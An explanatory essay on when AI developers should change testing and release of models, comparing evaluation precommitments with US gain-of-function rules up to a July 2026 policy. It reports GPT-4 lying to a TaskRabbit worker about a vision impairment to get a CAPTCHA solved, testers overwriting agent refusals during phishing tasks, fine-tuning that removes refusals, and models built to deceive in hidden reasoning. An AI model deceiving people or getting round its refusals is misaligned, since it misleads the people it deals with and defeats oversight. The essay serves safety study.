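# When an AI developer should change how it tests and releases models: commitments made in advance and the gain-of-function comparison

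## What it means to set conditions in advance

Companies that build advanced AI systems test new models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some of these companies also state, before anyone knows the results, which results would make them add protections, limit a release or stop work. Such a statement is called a precommitment.

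People who discuss precommitments in AI often draw a comparison with gain-of-function research in biology. These experiments give an organism a new or stronger property, and the disputed ones make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. AI testers face a similar difficulty because they sometimes have to make a model more capable of harm to find out how dangerous it can be.

### From training to release

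A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. Its developer trains it by running huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) notes that models learn their capabilities and behaviours during training and that current methods for steering this process are imperfect. A developer therefore has to test a model to learn what it can do.

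A model is usually in use before the public sees it. Staff work with it, testers probe it, and the developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Selected customers may get early access. The developer then releases it through a website, through a paid interface for programmers, or by publishing the weights. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #4* it had the core model ready the previous August. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Beth Barnes, who then led the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argued in a June 2023 interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*, that internal deployment could be almost as risky as release to everyone. She wanted developers to pass a safety test before they built a much larger model, not only before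 they released one.

The tests in question, dangerous-capability evaluations (or evaluations for short), check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. They vary greatly in how much work they take. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can run and score, take the least. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes one called the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot complex laboratory protocols, often from text and images together. Benchmarks allow comparison across companies and over time. The most demanding evaluations, Barnes explained in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, involve many researchers spending months probing one model. Her team did this kind of evaluation because it wanted to know whether a particular model was dangerous, and a benchmark score is not enough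 to determine that.

Much of the effort goes into elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, but also because it refused, lacked a tool or received a poor prompt. Barnes described her team's procedure. The testers imagined the easiest way an AI system could take control from people, picked out the hardest steps, and set the model those steps as tasks. They watched how it failed, asked whether a slightly different tool would have helped, supplied the tool and tried again. They also had people choose the best of several outputs, or correct a particular kind of mistake, to see whether the model had a deeper weakness. A stronger method is fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the wanted behaviour. It can stop a model from refusing, or from claiming to be unable to do something it can do.

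Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a capable model can do, such as filters on its answers, limits on who may use it and protection of its weights against theft. Containment is a narrower term for keeping a model under test from affecting anything outside the test. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough. It rises when the safeguards improve, so a developer cannot determine it from a test score alone.

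### The tests of GPT-4

These ideas gained wide attention with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the model's safety document, reports that OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to look for risks. As part of this work, ARC tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, meaning that it could copy itself to new servers, obtain money to pay for them, and keep going without human help. Barnes later described the threshold as whether a model could plausibly do this if no human resisted.

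ARC placed GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC told the model that it was running on a cloud server and had the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. Testers first asked for plans, then took the model through individual steps, such as renting a server with funds from a cryptocurrency wallet, and ran its commands on a real machine while a researcher supervised. The targets of a phishing attack, in which a false message tricks someone into giving up a password, were volunteers or ARC employees playing a role.

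In one famous episode, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution. An ARC employee had copied the model's messages into the chat and could have stopped at any point.

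GPT-4 did not pass the threshold. ARC reported in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* that the models it tested, including Anthropic's Claude, could not carry out the dangerous activities on their own but managed several of the necessary components. Barnes gave the example of a phishing campaign. GPT-4 could describe the steps, but it would send the email before building the website it linked to.

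That negative result deserves limited weight because ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, which OpenAI had since improved in ways relevant to the weaknesses ARC had found. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of autonomous replication. *AI #4* objected that "probably" is too weak to justify releasing a model, though it also welcomed the exercise as a rehearsal.

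### Precommitments, forecasts and hopes

ARC's report, as quoted in *AI #4*, said that if GPT-4 had passed the tests, "we expect labs would have taken immediate action to secure and contain their systems". This was a forecast of what other organisations would do, so if it had turned out wrong, no one would have broken a promise. To make a precommitment, OpenAI would have had to say before the tests what action it would take and which result would trigger it.

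Aspirations are even weaker. In its summary, ARC hoped that evaluations would become more rigorous as models became more capable. Nobody could say whether a developer had fulfilled such a hope, because it sets no condition and requires no action.

A developer can also gather evidence and decide afterwards, as OpenAI did on another question about GPT-4. It recruited forecasters to predict how the way it launched the model would affect the race among AI companies. They predicted that the race would accelerate less if OpenAI delayed the launch by a further six months and publicized it more quietly. The system card's section on this exercise, reproduced in full in *AI #4*, includes no rule for acting on the forecast. OpenAI remained free to weigh the forecast as it liked, and it launched without the further six-month delay.

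Some statements only partly set conditions in advance. OpenAI's charter, in a passage that the system card repeats, says that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter gives a "typical" condition, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. The action is fairly clear, but the condition is only an example, so most of the decisions would still be made after a rival came close.

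The timing matters because by the time a developer has a test result, it also has a finished model, perhaps a launch date, and rivals who may be close behind. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 by METR (Barnes's team, which previously used the ARC name), argues that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a rule before the result is known. Those who think catastrophe is near can accept the rule because they expect the condition to be met and development to halt, and those who think the worry is premature can accept it because they expect work to continue. METR says this argument holds only if the evaluations are accurate enough.

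### The parts of a precommitment

METR used the term "responsible scaling policy" for a document that links dangerous abilities to protections and decisions. The general term is "frontier safety framework". METR counts better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as scaling, along with larger models, so a developer can reach a limit without training a new model from scratch.

METR lists five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The first four make up the condition itself, and accountability concerns how outsiders can tell whether the developer is carrying it out. METR illustrates the first four with the example of a model that could help someone develop a biological weapon.

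| Component | What the developer must settle | The bioweapons example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which observed abilities would show that it is, or may well be, unsafe to continue | The model can guide a would-be terrorist in detail through biology protocols |
| Protections | Which measures are necessary to contain the risk | No user, inside or outside the company, can get this help; no malicious actor can steal the weights |
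| Evaluation | How to catch early warning signs promptly | The developer tests its systems for bioweapons-development ability |
| Response | What to do if a model passes the limit and protections cannot improve quickly | Without reliable restrictions on use, no deployment, even internally; without adequate security, secure the weights as far as possible and build no more such models until security is good enough |

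The response has two branches because the two protections guard against different people. Strong security guards against a thief who could copy the weights and run the model elsewhere, where restrictions on use wouldn't apply. Those restrictions are still needed for paying customers, who could misuse the model without stealing it. METR expects the ability to arrive together with valuable medical uses, and its example would let a developer that had both protections continue to deploy rather than give up the ability for good.

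METR's example refers to "strong capabilities in this area" without saying which score, or which success in a laboratory exercise, would count as strong. A working policy needs a trigger, which is an observable result, fixed in advance, that starts the response. The trigger is usually set below the capability threshold. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an evaluation meant as a possible "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution.

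METR expected voluntary commitments like these policies to fall short of containing the risk. In October 2023, it revised its introduction after some readers worried that it seemed to offer the policies as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate worldwide pause.

### How gain-of-function entered the discussion

ARC had given a model a goal of gaining power, supplied it with tools and corrected some of its mistakes. Several readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk write, thought this looked like strengthening a hazard to study it. In the discussion in March 2023, a member of ARC used the phrase "gain-of-function-like research" and wrote that ARC had to handle the risk carefully, especially with more intelligent models and riskier methods such as fine-tuning. The same person thought that ARC's evaluation was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover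 than the planned release of GPT-4, and that underestimating models was the larger danger at that point. Others, including Dyingwithdignity1, disagreed about the precautions. Dyingwithdignity1 thought the tests should be run in something like a high-security pathogen laboratory.

A commenter in the discussion then listed six potential dangers of "future evaluations / gain-of-function research":

1. Testers may find a model safe when it is dangerous.
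2. The chosen measure may switch from "safe" to "not safe" so late that nobody has time to notice and respond.
3. Repeated false alarms may destroy trust, so that people ignore the warning that is real.
4. The methods for bringing out dangerous abilities may be too powerful, given the chance that they leak to people who could not have developed them alone.
5. The methods may be too weak, so that bad actors can go much further than the testers did.
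6. The testers may have made no precommitment to stop once models are so dangerous that strengthening them further does more harm than good, even if nobody else yet believes it.

The list is a forum comment with no study behind it, and it gives no probabilities. It is useful for the conflicts it exposes. A tester who warns at weaker signs of danger will miss fewer dangerous models but raise more false alarms, a difficulty that METR also acknowledged six months later. Powerful elicitation shows more accurately what an attacker could achieve, but it also creates techniques that an attacker would want.

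The danger of reacting too late applied to ARC's test. John Wentworth, quoted in *AI #4*, pointed out that by the time a model can complete the whole replication task, its developer should already have stopped. People find ways to make models more capable after release, and some models have internet access even during training. He wanted the threshold for withholding a model to be slightly below full completion of the task.

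The biological comparison has also served a different purpose in AI policy. The forum post *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* discusses a loosely formed idea that campaigners might seek a ban on gain-of-function research to learn how to win a ban on dangerous AI. That proposal is about political skill, whereas the LessWrong list and the rules that governments have written for biology are about how research is conducted.

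### Testing and release

METR's bioweapons example and the commenter's call for a precommitment to stop concern different decisions. METR's example covers whether a developer may deploy a model internally, whether customers may use it and with which safeguards, and whether the developer may build more models like it. The commenter wanted a rule for when testers should stop making models more dangerous as part of their research.

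A rule for testing can cover the elicitation methods, the model's tools and network access, its containment, and who must approve the experiment. ARC was moving towards such a rule in 2023. Barnes said her team was forming a safety oversight board and would have to justify its experiments to the board before running them, so that enthusiasm for the work would not distort the team's judgement. A rule for release can cover who gets access, for which uses, and under what monitoring.

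The same test result may call for opposite changes to testing and release. If a model comes close to replicating on its own, its developer has reason to withhold it from customers but also to study it more intensively, under stronger containment. Under a policy of only "stop if the model is dangerous", it is unclear whether the developer should stop the release, the testing, or both.

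## How biology sets conditions on gain-of-function research

The United States government has set conditions on risky pathogen research since 2012. Its rules mainly determine which experiments it will fund, who must review them first, and when scientists must stop an experiment already under way.

Such a rule can name particular pathogens, describe a type of experiment, or cover any experiment with a certain expected outcome. A list of pathogens is easy to apply because scientists know which pathogen they are working with, but it misses organisms that nobody thought to include. A rule about outcomes covers those organisms too, but it requires someone to predict what an experiment will do. The US rules have combined these approaches in different ways and have come to rely less on lists over time.

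### From the ferret experiments to the 2024 policy

In 2011, two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ferrets catch and transmit influenza much as people do, so the experiments suggested that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, but they also produced a virus that might start a pandemic if it escaped.

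In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium, which they later extended to about a year. It applied to experiments that could make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The researchers agreed to it only after results from such experiments had caused an outcry, so it wasn't a precommitment.

The US government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could readily misuse to cause harm, in March 2012. The policy covered a project if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and scientists could expect it to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible. A companion policy in 2014 required universities and other institutions to identify these projects.

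In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause applied to work that scientists could reasonably expect to make a virus more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It lasted until December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, would put such grant proposals through an extra review.

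The 2017 review framework applied to research that scientists expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning a pathogen made more transmissible or more virulent that would probably spread widely among people and cause serious disease. The framework did not list the research it covered, so reviewers had to judge what an experiment would do and how the resulting organism would behave outside the laboratory.

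The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then combined the two systems in a single policy, written to replace the dual-use policies and the 2017 framework. The government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy* (2024) gives an issue date of 6 May 2024 and an effective date of 6 May 2025. As NIH explained, Category 1 covered dual-use research on a much longer list of agents, including every agent in the highest of the four risk groups NIH uses and most of those in the group below. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

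### The order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was to take effect. According to *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, a University of Minnesota guidance page for its researchers, the order paused research that could make a natural pathogen or toxin more dangerous to Americans. It also gave officials 120 days to develop a new policy.

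NIH acted quickly on the pause, announcing its first steps in an *Implementation Update* of 7 May 2025. A second *Implementation Update*, on 18 June, dealt with terminating or suspending particular projects. The definition in the June notice, which the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) reproduces, covers research that enhances an agent's pathogenicity or increases its transmissibility. The order covered research that sought or achieved any of seven listed outcomes, if that research could have significant consequences for society.

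The 120 days allowed for the replacement policy ended in early September 2025, but the policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months later.

| Date | Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Researchers' moratorium | Type of experiment: making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Researchers stopped voluntarily |
| 2012 and 2014 | Dual-use policies | 15 listed agents, plus one of seven expected effects | Review by agencies and institutions |
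| 2014–2017 | Funding pause | Three kinds of virus, plus an expected gain in harm or spread | No new federal funding |
| 2017 | Review framework | Expected outcome: an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Extra review before funding |
| 2024 | Combined policy | Category 1: listed agents and expected effects; Category 2: enhanced pandemic potential | Review by institutions and agencies |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Seven outcomes, plus significant consequences for society | Suspension until a new policy is in place |
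| July 2026 | Current policy | Seven outcomes in any biological agent, plus significant consequences for society | Funding ban or independent review, depending on the risk |

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". To fall under the ban, a project must meet two conditions. The first is that the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

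1. It makes the agent's effects more harmful. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules.
2. It disrupts a useful immune response to the agent, or makes a vaccine less effective.
3. It makes the agent resistant to a useful medical or agricultural treatment, or harder to detect.
4. It makes the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
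5. It changes which species or tissues the agent can infect.
6. It makes a human, animal or plant population more susceptible.
7. It creates or recreates an eradicated or extinct agent.

The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of these outcomes to the Fink Report, a 2004 study of how people might misuse biotechnology. The 2012 dual-use policy used nearly the same seven. The government's main change was to drop the list of agents. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new approach as centred on the research's potential consequences.

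Without a list, the first condition covers a lot of ordinary biology. The policy defines a biological agent as almost any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. Adapting a human virus to infect mice, a common way to prepare an animal model, changes which species the virus can infect. The second condition therefore has to separate dangerous projects from routine ones.

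That second condition is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's example is an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system no longer works properly. Harm to agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment also counts, and so can an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could itself lead to harm. If the research could contribute to a vaccine or treatment, assessors are instructed in a footnote to weigh that benefit against the possible damage.

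The policy has different rules for "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that could result in one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. This research can receive federal money only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure it doesn't meet the definition of dangerous research.

The policy also defines "has the potential" to mean that scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". They don't need to be confident that it will happen, but an outcome they consider technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The policy attaches no percentage to this standard and doesn't define "substantial risk" at all. A project with a substantial risk of a listed outcome is ineligible for funding, while one with a smaller but non-trivial chance can go to review, so a project's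 eligibility can depend on a boundary the policy doesn't define.

### Review before the work starts

The principal investigator, who is the project's lead scientist, makes the first assessment. Before applying for federal money, the investigator must state in writing whether the proposed work meets either definition. If it might, the investigator prepares an initial analysis of risks and benefits with the institution's review entity. This committee must have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, none with a conflict of interest in the research they review.

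If the funding agency is considering the proposal, the investigator and the committee then write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include changes to the experiment that will keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research, and safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on laboratory access. The review body can't use a good containment plan to justify approving research that meets the definition of prohibited research. One sentence in the policy is confusing on this point. It states that the mitigation plan is not a plan for allowing dangerous "or potential" gain-of-function research, but the policy elsewhere permits potential gain-of-function research after review.

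The agency sends these documents to the Independent Third-Party Review Body, a single board for the whole government. The board should give its recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving them, "to the extent practicable". Agency heads can request an expedited review when the potential benefits exceed the risks and the research is either necessary to respond to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or critical to national security. The board must set up procedures that allow it to complete these expedited reviews within 30 days.

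The board is only partly independent, because federal agencies establish it and government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts. But it must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report each year on its recommendations.

Most projects will never reach the board because their investigators will attest that the research falls outside both definitions. The board may audit a random selection of up to 25% of these attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum, so the board could comply while auditing very few.

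If an attestation is false, an agency can revoke current funding and exclude the researcher or institution from federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. It may also treat a violation by one scientist as a violation by the scientist's employer. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal summary, adds that institutions could face claims under the False Claims Act, the law the government uses against people who obtain federal money through false statements.

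### When an experiment produces an unexpected result

Suppose a university laboratory has a federal grant to test a drug against a respiratory virus in hamsters. The investigator expected no change in how the virus spreads and attested that the project fell outside both definitions, so the board never reviewed it. During the experiment, the virus starts to infect untreated animals in separate cages, which it had never done before.

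The virus now appears to be more transmissible, which is the fourth outcome on the list. This counts even though nobody intended it, because the definition covers research that "achieves" an outcome as well as research that seeks one. The remaining criterion is that the altered virus could cause serious harm to society. The investigator may not yet know whether it could, but the policy requires action as soon as the research "may meet" the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

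The investigator, who sees the result first, has the authority and the duty to halt the work immediately, without waiting for the independent board, which mainly reviews proposals and could take 90 days. Within 24 hours, the investigator must also notify the federal funding agency, the institution's review entity and its designated contact for dangerous gain-of-function research.

The policy has weaker rules for less alarming results:

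| Situation | Required response | Deadline for notification |
|---|---|---|
| A project that the board has not reviewed may now count as potential dangerous gain-of-function research | The investigator "should" halt, analyse the risks and benefits with the review entity, and inform the agency | None stated |
| The risk has increased in a project that the board has reviewed | The investigator "should" halt and notify the institution and the agency, to settle whether the mitigation plan needs changes or the project needs further review | None stated |
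| Any federally funded project may now meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research | The investigator "will" halt immediately and notify the institution and the agency | 24 hours |

An investigator could still be slow to recognise what has happened, especially when stopping would put a grant at risk. The policy penalises failure to "recognize and report" unanticipated dangerous research, so ignorance may not be a defence. It states no penalty for a false alarm, although one does delay the laboratory's work. This should encourage early reporting, but an investigator who is unsure whether a result matters may still hesitate, because reporting it will stop the work.

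The policy has much less detail on what happens next. It contains no procedure for restarting the experiment and doesn't specify what the laboratory should do with the altered virus. If the work meets the definition of prohibited research, it can't continue with federal money. Separate regulations on dangerous pathogens still apply and may govern how the laboratory stores or destroys the virus.

### Private money and computer models

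The funding ban applies only to federal money. A private company that takes none has no obligation under the policy. However, the policy "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so could affect their eligibility for federal funding later.

A university that takes federal life-sciences money has to check all of its life-sciences research against the definitions, including work that a foundation or company pays for. Each year, it must also report any potential or dangerous gain-of-function research with non-federal support to its main federal funder. The policy encourages the university to stop privately funded dangerous research but doesn't require it to. A footnote acknowledges that ending all such work in the United States would require further legislation. The executive order separately calls for a strategy on research without federal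 funding, as CITI Program, a provider of research-ethics training, notes.

The policy also broadly exempts computational work. Scientists can use federal money to develop biological models and software, and even to design new forms of biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or individual that the government designates as "of concern". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an actual organism from a design that would meet either definition.

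This boundary is clear and easy to check, but it doesn't fit well with the policy's own account of harm, which includes harm from information. A detailed design for a more dangerous virus could be hazardous even if its designers never build the virus. The exemption allows federal funding for the design and relies on other controls to stop someone else from building the virus.

OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but the policy gives this group no power to stop a project. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, had signed an open letter the month before, asking lawmakers to require companies that sell synthetic DNA online to screen orders and keep records. Such screening could catch a dangerous design when someone orders the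 DNA needed to make it.

### The dispute over the policy

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected soon after the policy's release. It warned that the policy broadly defines several categories of research whose closure would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, saw some value in the policy as a step towards getting other countries to meet American standards. For research inside the United States, he preferred investing in safer facilities and better training to imposing a prohibition.

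Other specialists made related criticisms in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argued that ending the funding would undermine outbreak prevention because scientists need to study the pathogens that pose the greatest risk. The consultant Brenna Doran questioned the need for another oversight committee, asking which gap in the existing safeguards it would fill and who would choose its members.

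The government stated its position when it issued the policy, not as a direct reply to ASM. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, describes the policy as "not intended to impede researchers' ability to conduct or publish basic or applied research". It adds that scientists may still develop essential medical products and bioterrorism countermeasures, and presents the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

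The government's assurance is about its intentions, so it doesn't fully answer ASM's concern about how much research the definitions could cover. The policy's text partly supports the government, since it allows potential gain-of-function research after review and requires reviewers to consider medical benefits. But it also supports ASM's complaint about breadth, since the seven outcomes apply to any biological agent and "substantial risk" is undefined.

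*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that vague language would make it harder to tell which studies the government will fund. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends that agencies adopt a transparent framework with defined, objective criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research.

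Wain-Hobson is more willing to leave room for judgement, and he welcomes case-by-case oversight of the uncertain cases because no list could anticipate everything that biologists might do. He also reads the policy as prohibiting the recreation of the 1918 influenza virus and experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. That reading seems right for federal funding, since their ferret experiments were designed to make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible. Most projects will be harder to classify, and two careful reviewers could disagree about whether an experiment's risk is substantial.

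### What is in place so far

The policy gave agencies 90 days from 20 July 2026, until about 18 October, to establish the independent review body. Guidance on how institutions should apply the policy is due after 120 days, on about 17 November, but the policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days to produce it, until mid-January 2027. NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the 120-day figure.

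Neither the board nor the guidance appears to be in place as of early October 2026. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the research as paused, pending the agency's own requirements. CITI Program's *Understanding the New USG Policy for High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced an online session on 28 September and said it would take place before the guidance came out. Both deadlines are still ahead, but the long delay to the policy itself is a reason to doubt that the agencies will meet them.

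The wait most affects research that the policy is supposed to allow. NIH will lift the suspension only when both the guidance and the review system are ready. Until then, projects that NIH has flagged as potential dangerous gain-of-function research remain paused, some since mid-2025, even though the policy would let researchers seek approval for them.

The halt-and-notify rule also depends on people whom some institutions may not have appointed yet. Institutions have 180 days, until about 16 January 2027, to create their review entities and designate their contacts. Before then, a scientist who gets an alarming result can still stop the experiment and call the funding agency, but may have no review entity or designated contact to notify at their institution.

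## When testing a model resembles gain-of-function research

Many tests of AI models do not make anything more dangerous. When testers ask a finished model a fixed list of virology questions, they learn about the model without changing it, much like a virologist who measures how fast an existing strain spreads. The comparison with gain-of-function research fits better when testers give a model an ability or tendency it lacked. Four kinds of work differ in what the testers change and what they leave behind.

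| Activity | What the testers change | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what a model does unaided | Nothing | A score |
| Eliciting more with tools and prompts | The model's surroundings | A more capable system, and a method for building it |
| Training a dangerous ability in | The model's weights | A more dangerous model |
| Building a deliberately misaligned model | The model's weights, so that it behaves badly | A model that misbehaves by design |

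### Measuring and eliciting

Testing a model unaided adds almost no danger, but the result can understate what an attacker could do with the model, because an attacker would give it tools. Elicitation partly corrects for this.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the ARC team's method. The team used programs like the one in the GPT-4 tests to turn GPT-4 and Claude into four agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps. They gave each agent 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file to stealing a real student's university login, with the student's consent. A person again supervised the agents and received any phishing emails in the student's place.

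The overseers also overrode refusals. When the model wrote "I cannot complete this task", they replaced the sentence with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let it continue. In one phishing run they made ten of these edits, about 6% of the agent's actions, and the agent still researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target. The agents completed only the easiest tasks on the list.

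The testers had turned a model that answers questions into one that acts, which is a real gain in what it can do. They did not alter the weights, though, and once they switched the program off, the main thing left was the knowledge of how to build it. They withheld the code and warned that their results put no upper limit on the risk, since someone else could build better tools or fine-tune the model. They said fine-tuning might help a great deal even if it wasn't aimed at replication. Measuring how much it would help requires doing the fine-tuning.

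### OpenAI's study of an open-weight model

OpenAI did such training before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own hardware, and the developer can't take it back. Developers had usually estimated the risk of such a release by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker could train the refusals away. They therefore trained the refusals away themselves, then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They called the method malicious fine-tuning.

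The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Their main technique was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. To remove refusals, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.

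For biology, they trained the model to search the web as it worked and gave it specialist material to learn from. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. They kept a harder, professional-level set for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

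They mainly compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", a level in its frontier safety framework. A model rated High in biology could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of experts at debugging protocols. On further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model, with web access.

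The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and in five simulated networks every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or dropping a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but needing so many would probably deter an attacker who had to stay hidden on a live system.

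A real attacker might do better than Wallace and colleagues, who acknowledged that their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they had not tried restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so their comparison with other open-weight models underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

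OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the ordinary model, while the company kept the fine-tuned versions private.

METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside, under a nondisclosure agreement, but did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. It only partly met an important request for clear criteria for what would count as High. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell which result would have stopped the release.

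This was gain-of-function research in the plain sense of the term, because OpenAI made a model better at work related to biological threats. The added danger turned out to be small, since the resulting model was on the whole no more capable than o3, which OpenAI already had. But nobody could be sure of that before the training, so precautions for such an experiment have to be adequate for the result the testers fear as well as the one they expect.

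### Model organisms

Biologists use fruit flies and mice as model organisms, simple creatures in which they can study a process that also occurs in people. AI researchers use the same term for models they deliberately build to be misaligned, meaning the models pursue aims their developers do not want. They study how such behaviour arises and whether they can detect or remove it.

Barnes described a possible experiment in which researchers train a model to be deceptive, planning the deception in hidden reasoning and claiming to be nice in visible reasoning. They give the model to a developer, who sees only the visible reasoning and tries to train the model to be good. The researchers then read the hidden reasoning. If the deception is still there, the developer's training method only changed how the model presents itself.

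The danger depends on how capable the model is. In the same kind of research, a weak model can learn to outwit a weak overseer after a long spell of good behaviour, and a commenter on LessWrong argued that studying this does not increase the risk of takeover. A sceptic there doubted that such demonstrations would convince anyone, because they might not apply to the situation people need to worry about. The commenter expected most machine-learning researchers to find them compelling, but noted that failures researchers deliberately produce in weak systems would not necessarily arise when developers do their best to prevent them. Researchers can therefore use a deliberately deceptive model organism to show that a training method fails to remove deception, but not to show how often deception would arise by itself.

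Barnes suggested a way to avoid creating the hazard. Researchers could train the model to make snide comments in its hidden reasoning, then see whether ordinary training removes them. The test would have the same structure, but a model that escaped would be rude rather than dangerous. This kind of substitute works for studying training methods, but not for finding out whether a model can design a pathogen, because testers then need to measure the dangerous ability itself.

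### The argument from relative risk

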